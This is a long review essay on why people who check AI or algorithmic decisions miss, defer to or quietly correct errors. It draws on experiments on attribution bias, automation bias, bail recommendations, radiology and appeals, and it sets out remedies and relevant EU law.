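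The students then learned whether their final answer was right. They rated, from 1 to 7, how much the result was due to their ability, their effort, the AI's advice and the difficulty of the task. Ren averaged the first two as internal causes and the last two as external causes, and combined them into an index:

bias = ½ × [(internal − external after right answers) + (external − internal after wrong answers)]

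On average, both groups of students took more credit for right answers than blame for wrong ones. The index averaged 0.42 for students who used ChatGPT freely and 0.21 for those who had to reflect. An index of zero would mean that students explained their right and wrong answers in the same way.

This result and the one Nyilasy and colleagues found could both be true, even though they look like opposites. Ren did not include a human adviser, and the students might have blamed a human even more than they blamed ChatGPT. Ren also left the students who worked alone out of the main comparison, because they had no AI advice to blame. The experiment therefore can't show whether using an AI makes people more self-serving.

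Blaming ChatGPT was also often fair. Among students who used it freely, its final recommendation was wrong on 33.7% of questions, and they accepted 62.4% of these wrong recommendations. This means about 21% of their answers were wrong ones that ChatGPT had recommended. In total, 27.6% of their answers were wrong, so ChatGPT had recommended about three quarters of their errors. The same calculation gives about half for the students who had to reflect. They may have blamed ChatGPT less just because it had led them to wrong answers less often.

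These calculations are rough because the published figures are inconsistent. Each question had one right answer, so if students got 72.4% right and accepted 62.4% of the wrong recommendations, they must have matched ChatGPT's answer on at least 81% of all questions. Ren reports 59%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

Unlike most people who oversee an AI, the students in the experiment found out when they were wrong. A student could abandon a correct answer because ChatGPT disagreed, learn that ChatGPT had been wrong and only then blame it. If Nadia defers to the software and nobody checks the call again, she may never learn that the software was wrong, so she would have no reason to blame anything.

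### How a mistake looks to other people

Overseers may also worry about their reputation. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine they were patients and watch a video of a technician scanning a leg for a blood clot. The technician made two errors or none. Depending on the version, he checked his work in a reference book, asked an AI to check it or had an AI monitor him automatically. The AI was always right, and the scan always succeeded in the end.

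Kim and colleagues combined the answers with those of 157 people from an earlier study of academic advising. The human expert's errors lowered all eight ratings of him, which covered expertise, integrity, goodwill, trust and willingness to use him again. Trust in the AI did not change significantly.

This reaction was reasonable, because the human had made mistakes and the AI had made none. Kim and colleagues also did not test directly whether opinions of the human changed more than opinions of the AI. But observers thought less of the expert even though every error had been corrected and none had caused harm. An overseer who raises a false alarm also risks this reaction. If Nadia flags a mark and a second check supports the software, her manager may think less of her even though the mark was correct throughout.

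Asking a machine for help, however, did not seem to make someone look less expert. In the medical study, people rated the technician's expertise at 4.99 out of 7 when he asked the AI to check his work and 4.61 when he had only the book, a difference that could be due to chance. They rated it higher, at 5.71, when the AI monitored him automatically. A few participants thought his requests for help showed uncertainty, while others thought they showed conscientiousness.

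No version of the video showed the technician catching a mistake by the AI, which is what an overseer is there to do. If observers give enough credit for a catch, one might make up for several false alarms.

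## What experiments show about people who review machine output

An error in the software's marks can go unreported in three ways. Nadia may miss it. She may defer, meaning she notices that a mark looks wrong but leaves it alone. Or she may correct the mark and tell nobody, so that Sam gets the right score but the people who maintain the software never hear about the fault. Of the 50 errors in 1,000 calls, she might miss 10, leave 10 alone, correct 20 without reporting them, and correct and report the last 10. A manager who counts only her reports can't tell which of the other 40 she missed, left alone or corrected.

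Self-blame could explain why Nadia defers or silently corrects an error, but not why she misses one, because she has to notice a disagreement before she can blame herself for it. Self-doubt might make her listen less carefully later, but it would have to come from earlier disagreements she noticed. Most experiments record only people's final answers, which makes it hard to tell whether they missed an error or deferred.

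### A score against a written assessment

Automation bias means following a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) tested for it in three Dutch experiments. Participants acted as members of a school board and chose which of three new teachers to let go. For each teacher, they had a written assessment from a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. All participants read that the scores were 95% accurate, but some read that an algorithm had produced them and others that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants could not follow both.

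| Study | Let the lowest-scoring teacher go (algorithm's score) | Let the lowest-scoring teacher go (consultants' score) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (605 citizens) | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 2 (904 citizens) | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 3 (1,345 civil servants) | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most people followed the written assessment, whoever had produced the score. The small differences among citizens could be due to chance, but the civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less than they followed the consultants (p = 0.006).

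The civil servants answered in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm to pick families for fraud checks, with nationality as one of its criteria. Asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm, a third of the civil servants mentioned this case. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference was small and could be due to chance (6.9% against 8.8%). The scandal may have made those who had known wary, although people who follow such news may differ in other ways too.

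Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, their term for following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In the second and third studies, some participants saw the lowest score assigned to a teacher named El Amrani, a name common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. In the second study, participants of Dutch descent let this teacher go more often than a teacher with the same score and a typical Dutch name (12.3% against 8.6%).

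The evidence for this effect is weak. It is statistically significant only in the one-sided test that the researchers had planned (p = 0.042), not in a two-sided test (p = 0.083). Most of the difference came from people who thought consultants had produced the score (12.9% against 6.2%). Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%, though this contrast between the two sources could be due to chance. The effect reversed among the civil servants, who let the Moroccan-Dutch teacher go less often (5.0% against 8.3%).

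These studies are reassuring about automation bias but provide little evidence about self-doubt. Participants had not assessed the teachers, so the score contradicted the human resources officer's opinion rather than their own. Those who rejected the score could rely on the officer's written opinion, whereas Nadia has only her own impression of the call. They may also have been wrong to reject it, because if the score really was 95% accurate, it might have been better evidence than one officer's remarks.

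### Correcting scores without seeing the pattern

*Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) used errors that were harder to spot than the obvious conflict in the school board task. In the study, 260 German speakers tried out a supposed hiring algorithm in two rounds, one for a manager's job and one for a software developer's. Each round showed eight applicants with a photo, a name, an age, some qualifications and a suitability score that participants could change. For half of the participants, the algorithm kept applicants with Turkish names off the final shortlist and scored them 10% below equally qualified applicants with German names.

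Afterwards, 54 of the 130 people who had used the biased algorithm agreed that it favoured German applicants, and 76 (58%) did not. But 15 of the 130 people who had used the fair algorithm also thought it favoured Germans. If the same share of the first group would have agreed whatever they had seen, the share who really detected the bias is lower than 54 out of 130 suggests:

(0.415 − 0.115) ÷ (1 − 0.115) ≈ 0.34

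So perhaps a third of participants detected the bias, even though the researchers asked them about it directly.

Yet people with the biased algorithm relied on it less, changing scores by 11.8 points on average, compared with 9.5 points for people with the fair one (p = 0.005). Based on the published averages for each applicant, their changes narrowed the gap between Turkish and German applicants by about 4 points compared with the fair group's changes. If the penalty was a full 10 points, that is a little under half of it.

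Many participants seem to have partly corrected a bias they didn't report when asked. Those who made larger changes were no more likely to say that the algorithm was biased (p = 0.52 and 0.54 in the two rounds). Participants who were dissatisfied with the shortlist were more likely to report the bias. In the manager round, 43 of the 83 dissatisfied participants did so, compared with 11 of the 47 satisfied ones.

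This is close to silent correction, although participants had no way to report a fault while they worked. Raising one applicant's score helps that applicant, but the next reviewer will get the same biased scores. Participants need not have blamed themselves to respond this way, since they may have treated each odd score as a separate error. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggest that some saw the unequal treatment but did not call it bias because they expected an algorithm to be neutral. People with more negative feelings about Turkish people were also somewhat less likely to report the bias, which fits selective adherence.

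### Following a recommendation for cover

A reviewer may also be sure that the machine is wrong and still follow it, because following it is safer. The best evidence that this happens outside the laboratory comes from bail hearings in Kentucky. In 2011 the state used a checklist that scored each defendant from 0 to 24 on the risk of missing court or being arrested again. Up to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. A court officer described the case to a judge by phone, and the judge decided within minutes whether the defendant had to post money bail.

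In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. The formula stayed the same and judges could already get the risk levels, so the recommendation gave them little new information about the defendant.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the law changed. Bail without money became about 50% more common in low- and moderate-risk cases, relative to high-risk ones. Part of this rise may have come from the law's requirement that judges consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had previously used in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, she attributes a 30% to 40% rise to the recommendation itself in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. Albright (2024), an earlier version of the paper, put the effect in such cases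 at 50%.

Judges still apparently required money in nearly half of the cases where the recommendation was not to. Before the law, they had set bail without money in 32% of all cases, and the new recommendation applied to about 90% of cases. Even if every lenient decision had been in that 90%, the rate there would have started at about 36% at most, and a 50% increase would have raised it to about 53%.

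Albright thinks that the recommendation worked by protecting judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public sees a mistake. If the judge demands money and the defendant stays in jail, nobody can find out whether release would have been safe. In her model, a judge requires money when:

chance of misconduct × blame for a visible mistake > chance of detention × cost of detaining someone

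Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, and rates the blame for a wrong release at 40. The expected blame from release is then 8. Demanding money has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which the judge rates as a burden of 10, so the expected burden is 5. Since that is lower than 8, the judge demands money. Now suppose a recommendation to release halves the blame, because the judge can point to the state legislature. The expected blame falls to 4, and the judge lets the defendant go. The judge still puts the risk at 20% and has no new doubts about their own judgment.

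Nadia could reason the same way. If she leaves a wrong mark alone and Sam complains, she can blame the software, but if she changes a mark wrongly, the mistake is hers. Leaving the mark alone for this reason would look the same as self-doubt, as it would if she feared embarrassment.

Albright infers this motive from the judges' decisions and did not ask them about it. The recommendation came from a statute, so some judges may have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes. Saving effort is a less likely explanation, since a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words to the court officer, such as "flight risk". Those words describe the defendant, so even a complete list of them would not show whether judges thought the formula was wrong.

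The right to override can also expose a reviewer to blame. In four experiments by Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*), observers held people more responsible for a machine's mistake if those people could in theory have taken control, even when they lacked the time or ability to do so. Reviewers seem to share this view, since people in the experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues took more responsibility for an error when their partner was an AI. A recommendation from a legislature may therefore protect someone from blame better than one from software that an employer has told them to check.

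### Doctors and wrong suggestions

Much of the research on reviewing AI output concerns medical images, and reviewers in these studies deferred far more than those in the Dutch experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

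| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The Dutch participants were given the contrary evidence in a table, whereas the radiologists had to find it in an image. Some radiologists probably missed the error, while others may have noticed it and deferred to the system. Experience would help with both problems, so the experienced radiologists' better results do not show which was more common.

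Training in AI does not remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Physicians who received suggestions with deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than those who received correct ones. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. It used GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. The comparison does not show whether the physicians suspected the errors.

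Another experiment comes closer to isolating deference. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) classified breast images and separately chose what should happen to the patient next. The AI sometimes gave them a wrong risk estimate. In 19.4% of the cases that residents classified correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI. They did the opposite, choosing the right plan after a wrong classification, in only 4.3% of evaluations.

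These residents had read the image correctly but did not act on their reading. They may have doubted it, or they may have trusted it but thought it safer to follow the AI, especially if ignoring a high estimate could mean missing a cancer. The second explanation resembles Albright's account of the judges. Some residents may also not have noticed that their classification and the AI's estimate disagreed.

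Asking doctors why they revised a judgment after seeing an AI's output reveals only a little. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents rated mammograms, saw an AI's output and could then revise their ratings. Those who changed a category gave a fairly even mix of reasons: the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, they trusted it more than their first judgment, or the reason was something else or unclear. Those who changed only their confidence rating mostly said they trusted the AI more than their first judgment.

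A resident who trusts the AI more than her own first judgment may think highly of the AI, think poorly of herself, or both. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) criticizes earlier research for overlooking this distinction. It argues that too little self-confidence, as well as too much trust in the AI, can lead people to accept wrong advice. Only the lack of self-confidence would resemble self-blame.

Doctors also sometimes trust AI too little. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examining images of Barrett's esophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases. Experts were more reluctant than non-experts to trust the AI and remained more confident whether the AI was right or wrong. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if self-doubt makes reviewers defer, but experts also have better reasons for confidence.

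### How confident people are when they defer

If self-doubt causes deference, people should feel unsure when they defer. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* offers some support for this. In one version of the experiment, participants made their own decision before they saw an AI's advice. They were more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted it. But the difficulty of the task could also explain this, because people who find a pair of faces hard to match will be both less confident and more willing to switch. Participants were also no more confident when they rightly switched to the AI's answer than when they made a mistake. The researchers conclude that people who have already formed a judgment treat contradictory AI advice with considerable scepticism.

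In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), wrong advice made people more confident. Participants could decline to answer questions. When they earned nothing for being right, those with access to an AI answered more questions than those without it, but gave far fewer correct answers (9.2%, compared with 27.5%). They were also about two and a half times as confident. So some participants with the AI must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out.

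Participants were more certain of answers they had taken from the AI, which we would not expect if they were dwelling on their own failings. Paying them for accuracy also led them to rely on the AI less and override it more often. Payment should have made less difference if they had deferred because they thought themselves incapable. But someone can feel sure of an answer because a machine gave it and still lack confidence in themselves.

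Whether people accept an AI's judgment also depends on what it concludes. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were honest after an AI had judged them. When the AI was fairly inaccurate, people's judgments differed from its verdict much more if it had called a statement deceptive than if it had called it truthful. They also differed more when the AI expressed more confidence. The effect of confidence may be partly arithmetic, since people who stay near the middle of the scale whatever the AI does will be further from its judgments when those are more extreme. The reluctance to accept accusations is harder to explain this way, and it could lead a reviewer of fraud alerts to dismiss too many.

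### Blaming oneself for bad advice

The closest evidence on self-blame comes from a chess experiment. In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) conclude that people often "misattribute blame to themselves" and keep relying on a poor AI. Their dataset, *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (2022), describes the experiment. One hundred people each solved 30 chess puzzles. For each puzzle, they chose a move, saw an AI's suggestion and made a final move. They then learned how good that move was and rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. The AI's suggestions were right 80% of the time in one part and 20% in the other, and either part could come first.

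Participants' confidence in themselves, not in the AI, determined whether they accepted its suggestions. Bad suggestions also lowered that self-confidence. A player who accepts a bad suggestion and learns that the move was poor can therefore lose confidence and become more likely to accept the next suggestion. The feedback made this more likely because it covered only the final move, so a player who had given up a good move for a bad one might never learn that the first choice was better.

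This is how self-blame might stop Nadia from correcting errors, but the experiment did not measure blame. The dataset lists moves, feedback and confidence, but no question about causes. A player could lose confidence after a bad suggestion because they blamed themselves for the poor move, or because they reasonably concluded that they were bad at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* describes a related experiment in which people designed trusses, the frameworks that hold up roofs and bridges. Their confidence in themselves fell when the AI's accuracy changed, whether it got worse or better. This makes the first reading, that people blame themselves for the AI's mistakes, less certain, because self-blame alone would not explain why they lost confidence when the AI improved. The change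 in accuracy may itself have unsettled them.

In another game, people seemed to blame an AI. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people command a fleet with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Players divided five aircraft between the two tasks over up to seven minutes, and saw their result only when the game ended. After a bad result, they tended to fault one of the advisers, and often changed decisions that had little to do with the failure. Parakh and Feigh, too, inferred blame from what people did next. Their players had two advisers they could easily blame, which the chess players did not. The study was also small, and all the participants played video games.

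### An experiment on blame and flagging

None of these experiments asked reviewers whether they blamed themselves when they disagreed with the machine, and none counted how many errors people reported. The students in Ren's study rated the causes of their right and wrong answers, but only after learning which answers were right, and they had no way to flag ChatGPT's mistakes. It is therefore still unknown whether self-blame stops reviewers from flagging errors.

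An experiment could test this with a task like Nadia's. Reviewers would mark each call and rate their confidence before seeing a second mark. They could then keep or change their own mark and, separately, report the second one as faulty. Researchers would plant errors in the second marks for calls where several experts agreed on the right answer. A reviewer whose first mark had the same error would have missed it. One who changed a correct mark to the planted one would have deferred, and one who kept a correct mark without reporting the error would have corrected it silently.

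Researchers would tell some reviewers that the second mark came from software and others that it came from a trained colleague. Both groups would see the same marks and the same stated accuracy. Without this comparison, researchers could mistake ordinary self-doubt for an effect of machines. After a disagreement, reviewers would rate how much it was due to their ability, their attention, an error in the second mark or an ambiguous case. They would say separately whether they felt at fault. These questions might prompt reviewers to reconsider, so researchers should put them to only a randomly chosen half of the reviewers.

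Ratings alone cannot show that self-blame stops reviewers from reporting errors, because people may blame themselves to justify a decision they have already made. The researchers would also have to change how reviewers see themselves. They could tell a random half that they had done very well on a practice test and the others that they had done badly, much as Li and colleagues did with their test about AI. To separate reviewers' self-doubt from a wish to protect themselves, the researchers would have some report errors anonymously and others report them by name and face a penalty for false alarms.

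If self-doubt keeps people quiet, those who believe they failed the practice test should report fewer errors even when anonymous. If people stay quiet mainly to protect themselves, anonymity should increase reports whatever their practice result. If a bad practice result reduces reports equally whether the second mark came from software or a colleague, the problem is not specific to machines.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose that 60% of confident reviewers report a planted error and only 50% of doubtful ones do. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with one planted error per person, each group needs about:

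7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 384 people

Researchers would need about twice as many people in each of four groups, or roughly 3,000 in total, to test whether the effect of self-doubt is stronger with software than with a colleague by the same 10 percentage points. They could use fewer people by planting several errors for each reviewer. But reviewers who keep finding errors will probably trust the second mark less, and may then report more than they would in a job where errors are rare.

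## What makes people question a score again

Sam may not challenge his 2 out of 5 because he trusts the software, because an appeal would probably cost him more than he would gain, or because nobody who hears the appeal can change the score. Each reason needs a different remedy. If he learns that the software mishears his accent, he would still lose a day's pay by appealing, and making the appeal free won't help if he is sure he deserved the rating.

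### Beliefs about the machine

A general warning that machines make mistakes seems to do little. In Choi and Chao's experiment, the reminder about bias made the AI seem only slightly less fair, if at all. Such a warning also applies equally to right and wrong scores, so it gives Sam no reason to doubt his own in particular. It would help him more to learn how the software reached his score, or that colleagues with his accent all got a 2.

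People ask for the specific reasons behind a decision. For *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who let out their homes to tourists, asking about software that a city could use to detect illegal lets. Nearly all judged such a system's integrity by the basis for its decisions, and they wanted to know which rule they had supposedly broken. One asked how the size of his flat and a neighbour's complaint could prove anything.

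But in a follow-up experiment, 223 people saw no more integrity in software that checked a property against set conditions than in software that calculated a probability. People may want reasons without thinking better of a system that provides them. That hardly matters to someone who wants to challenge a score. Sam needs a reason he can check against his recordings, whether or not it makes him trust the software.

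### The cost of objecting

Sam's appeal is worth £30 to him but would cost him £100 in unpaid leave. If his employer cut the work of appealing to two hours, it would cost him about £25, and he would have a reason to try even without the transcripts that would improve his chances.

Organisations often make it harder to question a score. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, cite reports that American states using algorithms failed to tell people about decisions, explained them inadequately or gave too little information about how to appeal. A person in that position has to do research before she can appeal.

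Experiments on appeals have mostly measured how much people want the right to one. The most detailed is reported in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026). In this conjoint experiment, 1,919 American job seekers each saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose the one in each pair they would rather have assess them. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%) and four other features.

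| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that people chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A human decides after the AI makes suggestions, instead of the AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides among applicants who pass the AI's screening, instead of the AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human looks again at a rejection if the applicant appeals | 15.6 |
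| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

Half of the systems offered an appeal, so a 15.6-point rise means people chose those systems about 58% of the time and the others about 42%.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether people value an appeal more when errors are common. They should if they want it only to correct mistakes. In this experiment, each percentage point off the error rate was worth about 1.4 points of choice (28.5 ÷ 20). Suppose applicants expect an appeal to reverse half of all wrongful rejections:

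value at a 10% error rate = 0.5 × 10 × 1.425 ≈ 7 points

value at a 30% error rate = 0.5 × 30 × 1.425 ≈ 21 points

The value of an appeal should then rise by about 14 points, but it hardly changed. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt ruled out a change of more than 3 points in either direction.

Applicants probably valued an appeal largely for something other than reversing wrongful rejections, such as being treated with respect. Low expectations of success could explain a rise below 3 points only if applicants thought an appeal would reverse about a tenth of wrongful rejections at most. Such an appeal would be worth about 3 points at a 20% error rate, not 15.6. Alternatively, as the researchers acknowledge, people may trust appeals less when a system makes more errors, which could cancel out the greater need for one.

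A second comparison supports the first explanation. People slightly preferred that a human decide after hearing the AI's suggestions, rather than see only the applicants the AI has let through. Only in the first arrangement can the human accept someone the AI would wrongly reject, yet the preference did not grow as errors became more common.

Employers therefore can't assume that applicants will stop wanting a way to appeal if the system becomes more accurate. But this experiment doesn't show whether people would actually appeal, because the appeals were imaginary and free, and nobody had received a rejection. Some people also put up with systems they disapprove of. About 8% of the job seekers doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that use it.

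The option to appeal made much less difference in a British experiment on welfare benefits. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) surveyed 1,462 people, about half of whom received Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. For each of 20 combinations of shorter waits and more wrongful refusals, participants rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some read that claimants could appeal to a public servant.

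People who read about the appeal believed in it, but the information barely affected the preferences of the 739 people who answered for themselves (β = 0.03, p = 0.21). Claimants and non-claimants differed by 5.7 points out of 100 (β = −0.09), so an effect of 0.03 is about 2 points. The Max Planck Society's press release, *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), says that the information slightly increased trust, but an increase that small could easily be chance. The test also covered claimants and non-claimants together, so it does not show how claimants alone reacted.

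The two experiments may disagree because the job seekers compared systems with and without an appeal side by side, while each British participant saw only one arrangement. Seeing both draws attention to the difference. Yurrita and colleagues describe similar findings from research on complex decisions, where people preferred a human working with an algorithm only if they could compare the two options directly. The British participants were also choosing between an AI and a public servant, and an appeal to a human adds little for someone who can have one from the start.

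Real claimants are more like the British participants, because they normally deal with a single system. A line in a refusal letter about the right to appeal may therefore have little effect on its own. Officials also can't safely guess what claimants would find acceptable. Even when researchers paid them for accurate guesses, non-claimants overestimated by 4.2 points how willing claimants were to let an AI decide.

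### Authority to change the result

In the hiring experiment, giving a human the final decision was worth about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) suggest one reason in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*. They think people want control over a decision because it improves their chance of a good result, and that a human reviewer seems easier to influence than an algorithm. In their online study, people who wanted more control over their lives also had a stronger preference for human review. But Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt cite an experiment in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

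The human's role may also matter. In the experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, participants read about one of two ways to enforce the rules on holiday lets. In one, the AI's assessment of a property led directly to a warning letter. In the other, the AI flagged the property and a civil servant used their own judgment to decide whether to send the letter.

People thought the arrangement with the civil servant was more competent, better intentioned and more honest than the one without, and they rated it about 1.25 points fairer on a 7-point scale. They still rated its goodwill below zero on a scale from −3 to 3, with an average of −0.49, compared with −1.68 without the civil servant.

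Two earlier studies found no significant benefit from adding a human, but in those the human only supervised the AI, either watching over every decision or stepping in when the AI was unsure. Yurrita and colleagues think their result differs because the civil servant in their study made the decision. That is plausible, but they did not include a supervising human for comparison, and their questions also differed from those in the earlier studies.

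People might even challenge a score less often when the process seems fairer. Treyger and colleagues' respondents objected less to decisions by human staff, mainly because they thought the human process was fairer. If Sam's employer has a manager approve every rating, Sam may think the process is fairer and stop looking for mistakes, even if the manager never listens to a call. A manager with authority over the ratings helps Sam only if they examine the evidence and sometimes change the result.

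### Getting reviewers to speak up

Managers are often allowed to reject a machine's ratings, but they don't necessarily do so to correct errors. UNSW Business School's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys in which 242 experienced managers each evaluated an imaginary employee with help from an algorithm that scored customer relationships. About 60% used the rating when it was high, and about 42% used it when it was low. Those who avoided the low rating seemed worried about their relationship with the employee rather than about a technical flaw.

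Use of the low rating rose to 63% when managers could change how much weight the algorithm gave to different parts of the customer feedback. Letting them adjust the final score did not make them more willing to use a low rating. The researchers attribute the increase to managers feeling that they understood how the algorithm worked. If the managers were split evenly among the six versions of the experiment, each version had only about 40, so a 21-point difference has a margin of error of about the same size.

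People can use more ratings without getting better at detecting the wrong ones. Suppose 20 of every 100 low ratings are wrong and managers can't tell which. If they use 42% of low ratings, they use about 8 of the wrong ones, and if they use 63%, they use about 13. They also use more of the correct ones, which may outweigh the extra errors, but the experiment did not measure whether anyone could tell correct ratings from wrong ones.

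Access to the calculation could help a reviewer find errors. If Nadia can see that the software deducts marks for long calls, she may realise that Sam loses marks for being patient. But she might also keep changing the weights until she gets the score she wants. Managers who were happy with a high rating accepted it however much control they had, so this remedy would not correct undeserved high ratings.

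#### Paying for mistaken flags

An employer could reward Nadia for flags that turn out to be wrong, provided she gave a sensible reason. Flags that turn out to be right are not enough to protect her, because at 95% accuracy the software is wrong in only 17% of their disagreements. From her own point of view, a flag is worth raising when:

chance of being right × reward > chance of being wrong × (embarrassment − compensation)

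Suppose a confirmed flag earns her £20 and a false alarm causes her £15 worth of embarrassment. Without compensation, she should flag a mark only if she is more than 43% sure that the software is wrong (15 ÷ 35). If her employer pays her £12 for each reasonable false alarm, the threshold drops to 13% (3 ÷ 23) and she will flag a typical disagreement. But if the compensation reaches £15, she gains by flagging every mark, including those she agrees with. Her employer therefore has to pay less than the embarrassment is worth to her, but can only guess that amount.

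The evidence for this remedy is indirect, because it comes from two studies that didn't reward anyone for a reasonable mistake. The Kentucky judges in Albright's study released more defendants once a recommendation gave them some protection from blame, so people in authority seem to decide differently when they expect less blame for a mistake. In the experiment where participants could decline to answer, paying them for correct answers made them override the AI more often.

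#### Recording the reviewer's judgment first

Nadia could also enter her own mark before she sees the software's. Answering first seemed to make people more sceptical in the face-matching experiment. But the chess players in Chong and colleagues' study and the students in Ren's also answered first, and they still accepted wrong suggestions.

A recorded first judgment is more useful if the employer automatically sends every disagreement with the score to a second reviewer. Self-doubt or embarrassment then can't stop a review, because Nadia doesn't have to decide whether to flag the disagreement. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at Virginia Tech, where human readers and an AI assess applicants' essays and a discrepancy between their assessments triggers a further step.

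Whether this is worth the money depends on the software's accuracy. With Nadia right about 80% of calls, a check costing £5 and a corrected mark worth £60, the figures for 1,000 calls are:

| Software's accuracy | Disagreements to check | Cost of checks | Errors among them | Value of correcting them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 230 | £1,150 | 40 | £2,400 |
| 99% | 206 | £1,030 | 8 | £480 |

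At 99% accuracy, the employer would do better to send only the disagreements where Nadia was confident.

#### Planting known errors

An employer can also plant wrong marks and see whether reviewers catch them. Researchers use this method to measure deference, as Dratsch and colleagues did with radiologists, and companies that employ data labellers use test questions in a similar way. These uses are good evidence that planted errors can expose a problem, but they do not show that planting errors makes reviewers catch more of the real ones.

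Planting errors might make people readier to question a score. If Nadia's employer plants 50 wrong marks among 1,000 calls, and the software has already marked 50 others wrongly, she will disagree with 80 of the wrong marks and 180 of the right ones. The mark will then be wrong in 31% of her disagreements instead of 17%. If her employer tells her the results, she will learn that her doubts are right nearly twice as often, and she may be readier to voice them. She may also come to distrust the real marks too much, and the employer has to remove every planted error before it affects anyone's pay.

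#### Keeping a record of corrections

None of this helps the people who maintain the software if Nadia corrects marks without telling them. The law firm DLA Piper advises organisations to record and analyse overrides and to use patterns of disagreement when they update a system. The German hiring experiment suggests how this could work, because analysing participants' changes to the scores could have revealed evidence of a bias that most of them never reported.

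### What European law requires

If Sam worked in the European Union, he might have a legal right to contest his rating. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations can make such decisions if the person consents or a contract requires it. In those cases Article 22(3), which Lyons and colleagues quote, gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, "to express his or her point of view and to contest the decision". Guidance suggests that the organisation must review the decision internally, but does not specify how.

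The word "solely" limits this right. If a manager really considers Sam's rating before it affects his pay, the employer can argue that Article 22 does not apply.

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 86*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, Sam can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision that a human made with its help, and of the decision's main elements, but not a new score. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must also rely on a system that the Act lists as high-risk, such as software for recruiting and evaluating workers.

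Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people like Nadia can oversee them effectively. According to Holistic AI's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, and disregard or reverse that output. This gives Nadia the authority to overrule the software, but awareness of automation bias may not help her much if she keeps quiet out of embarrassment.

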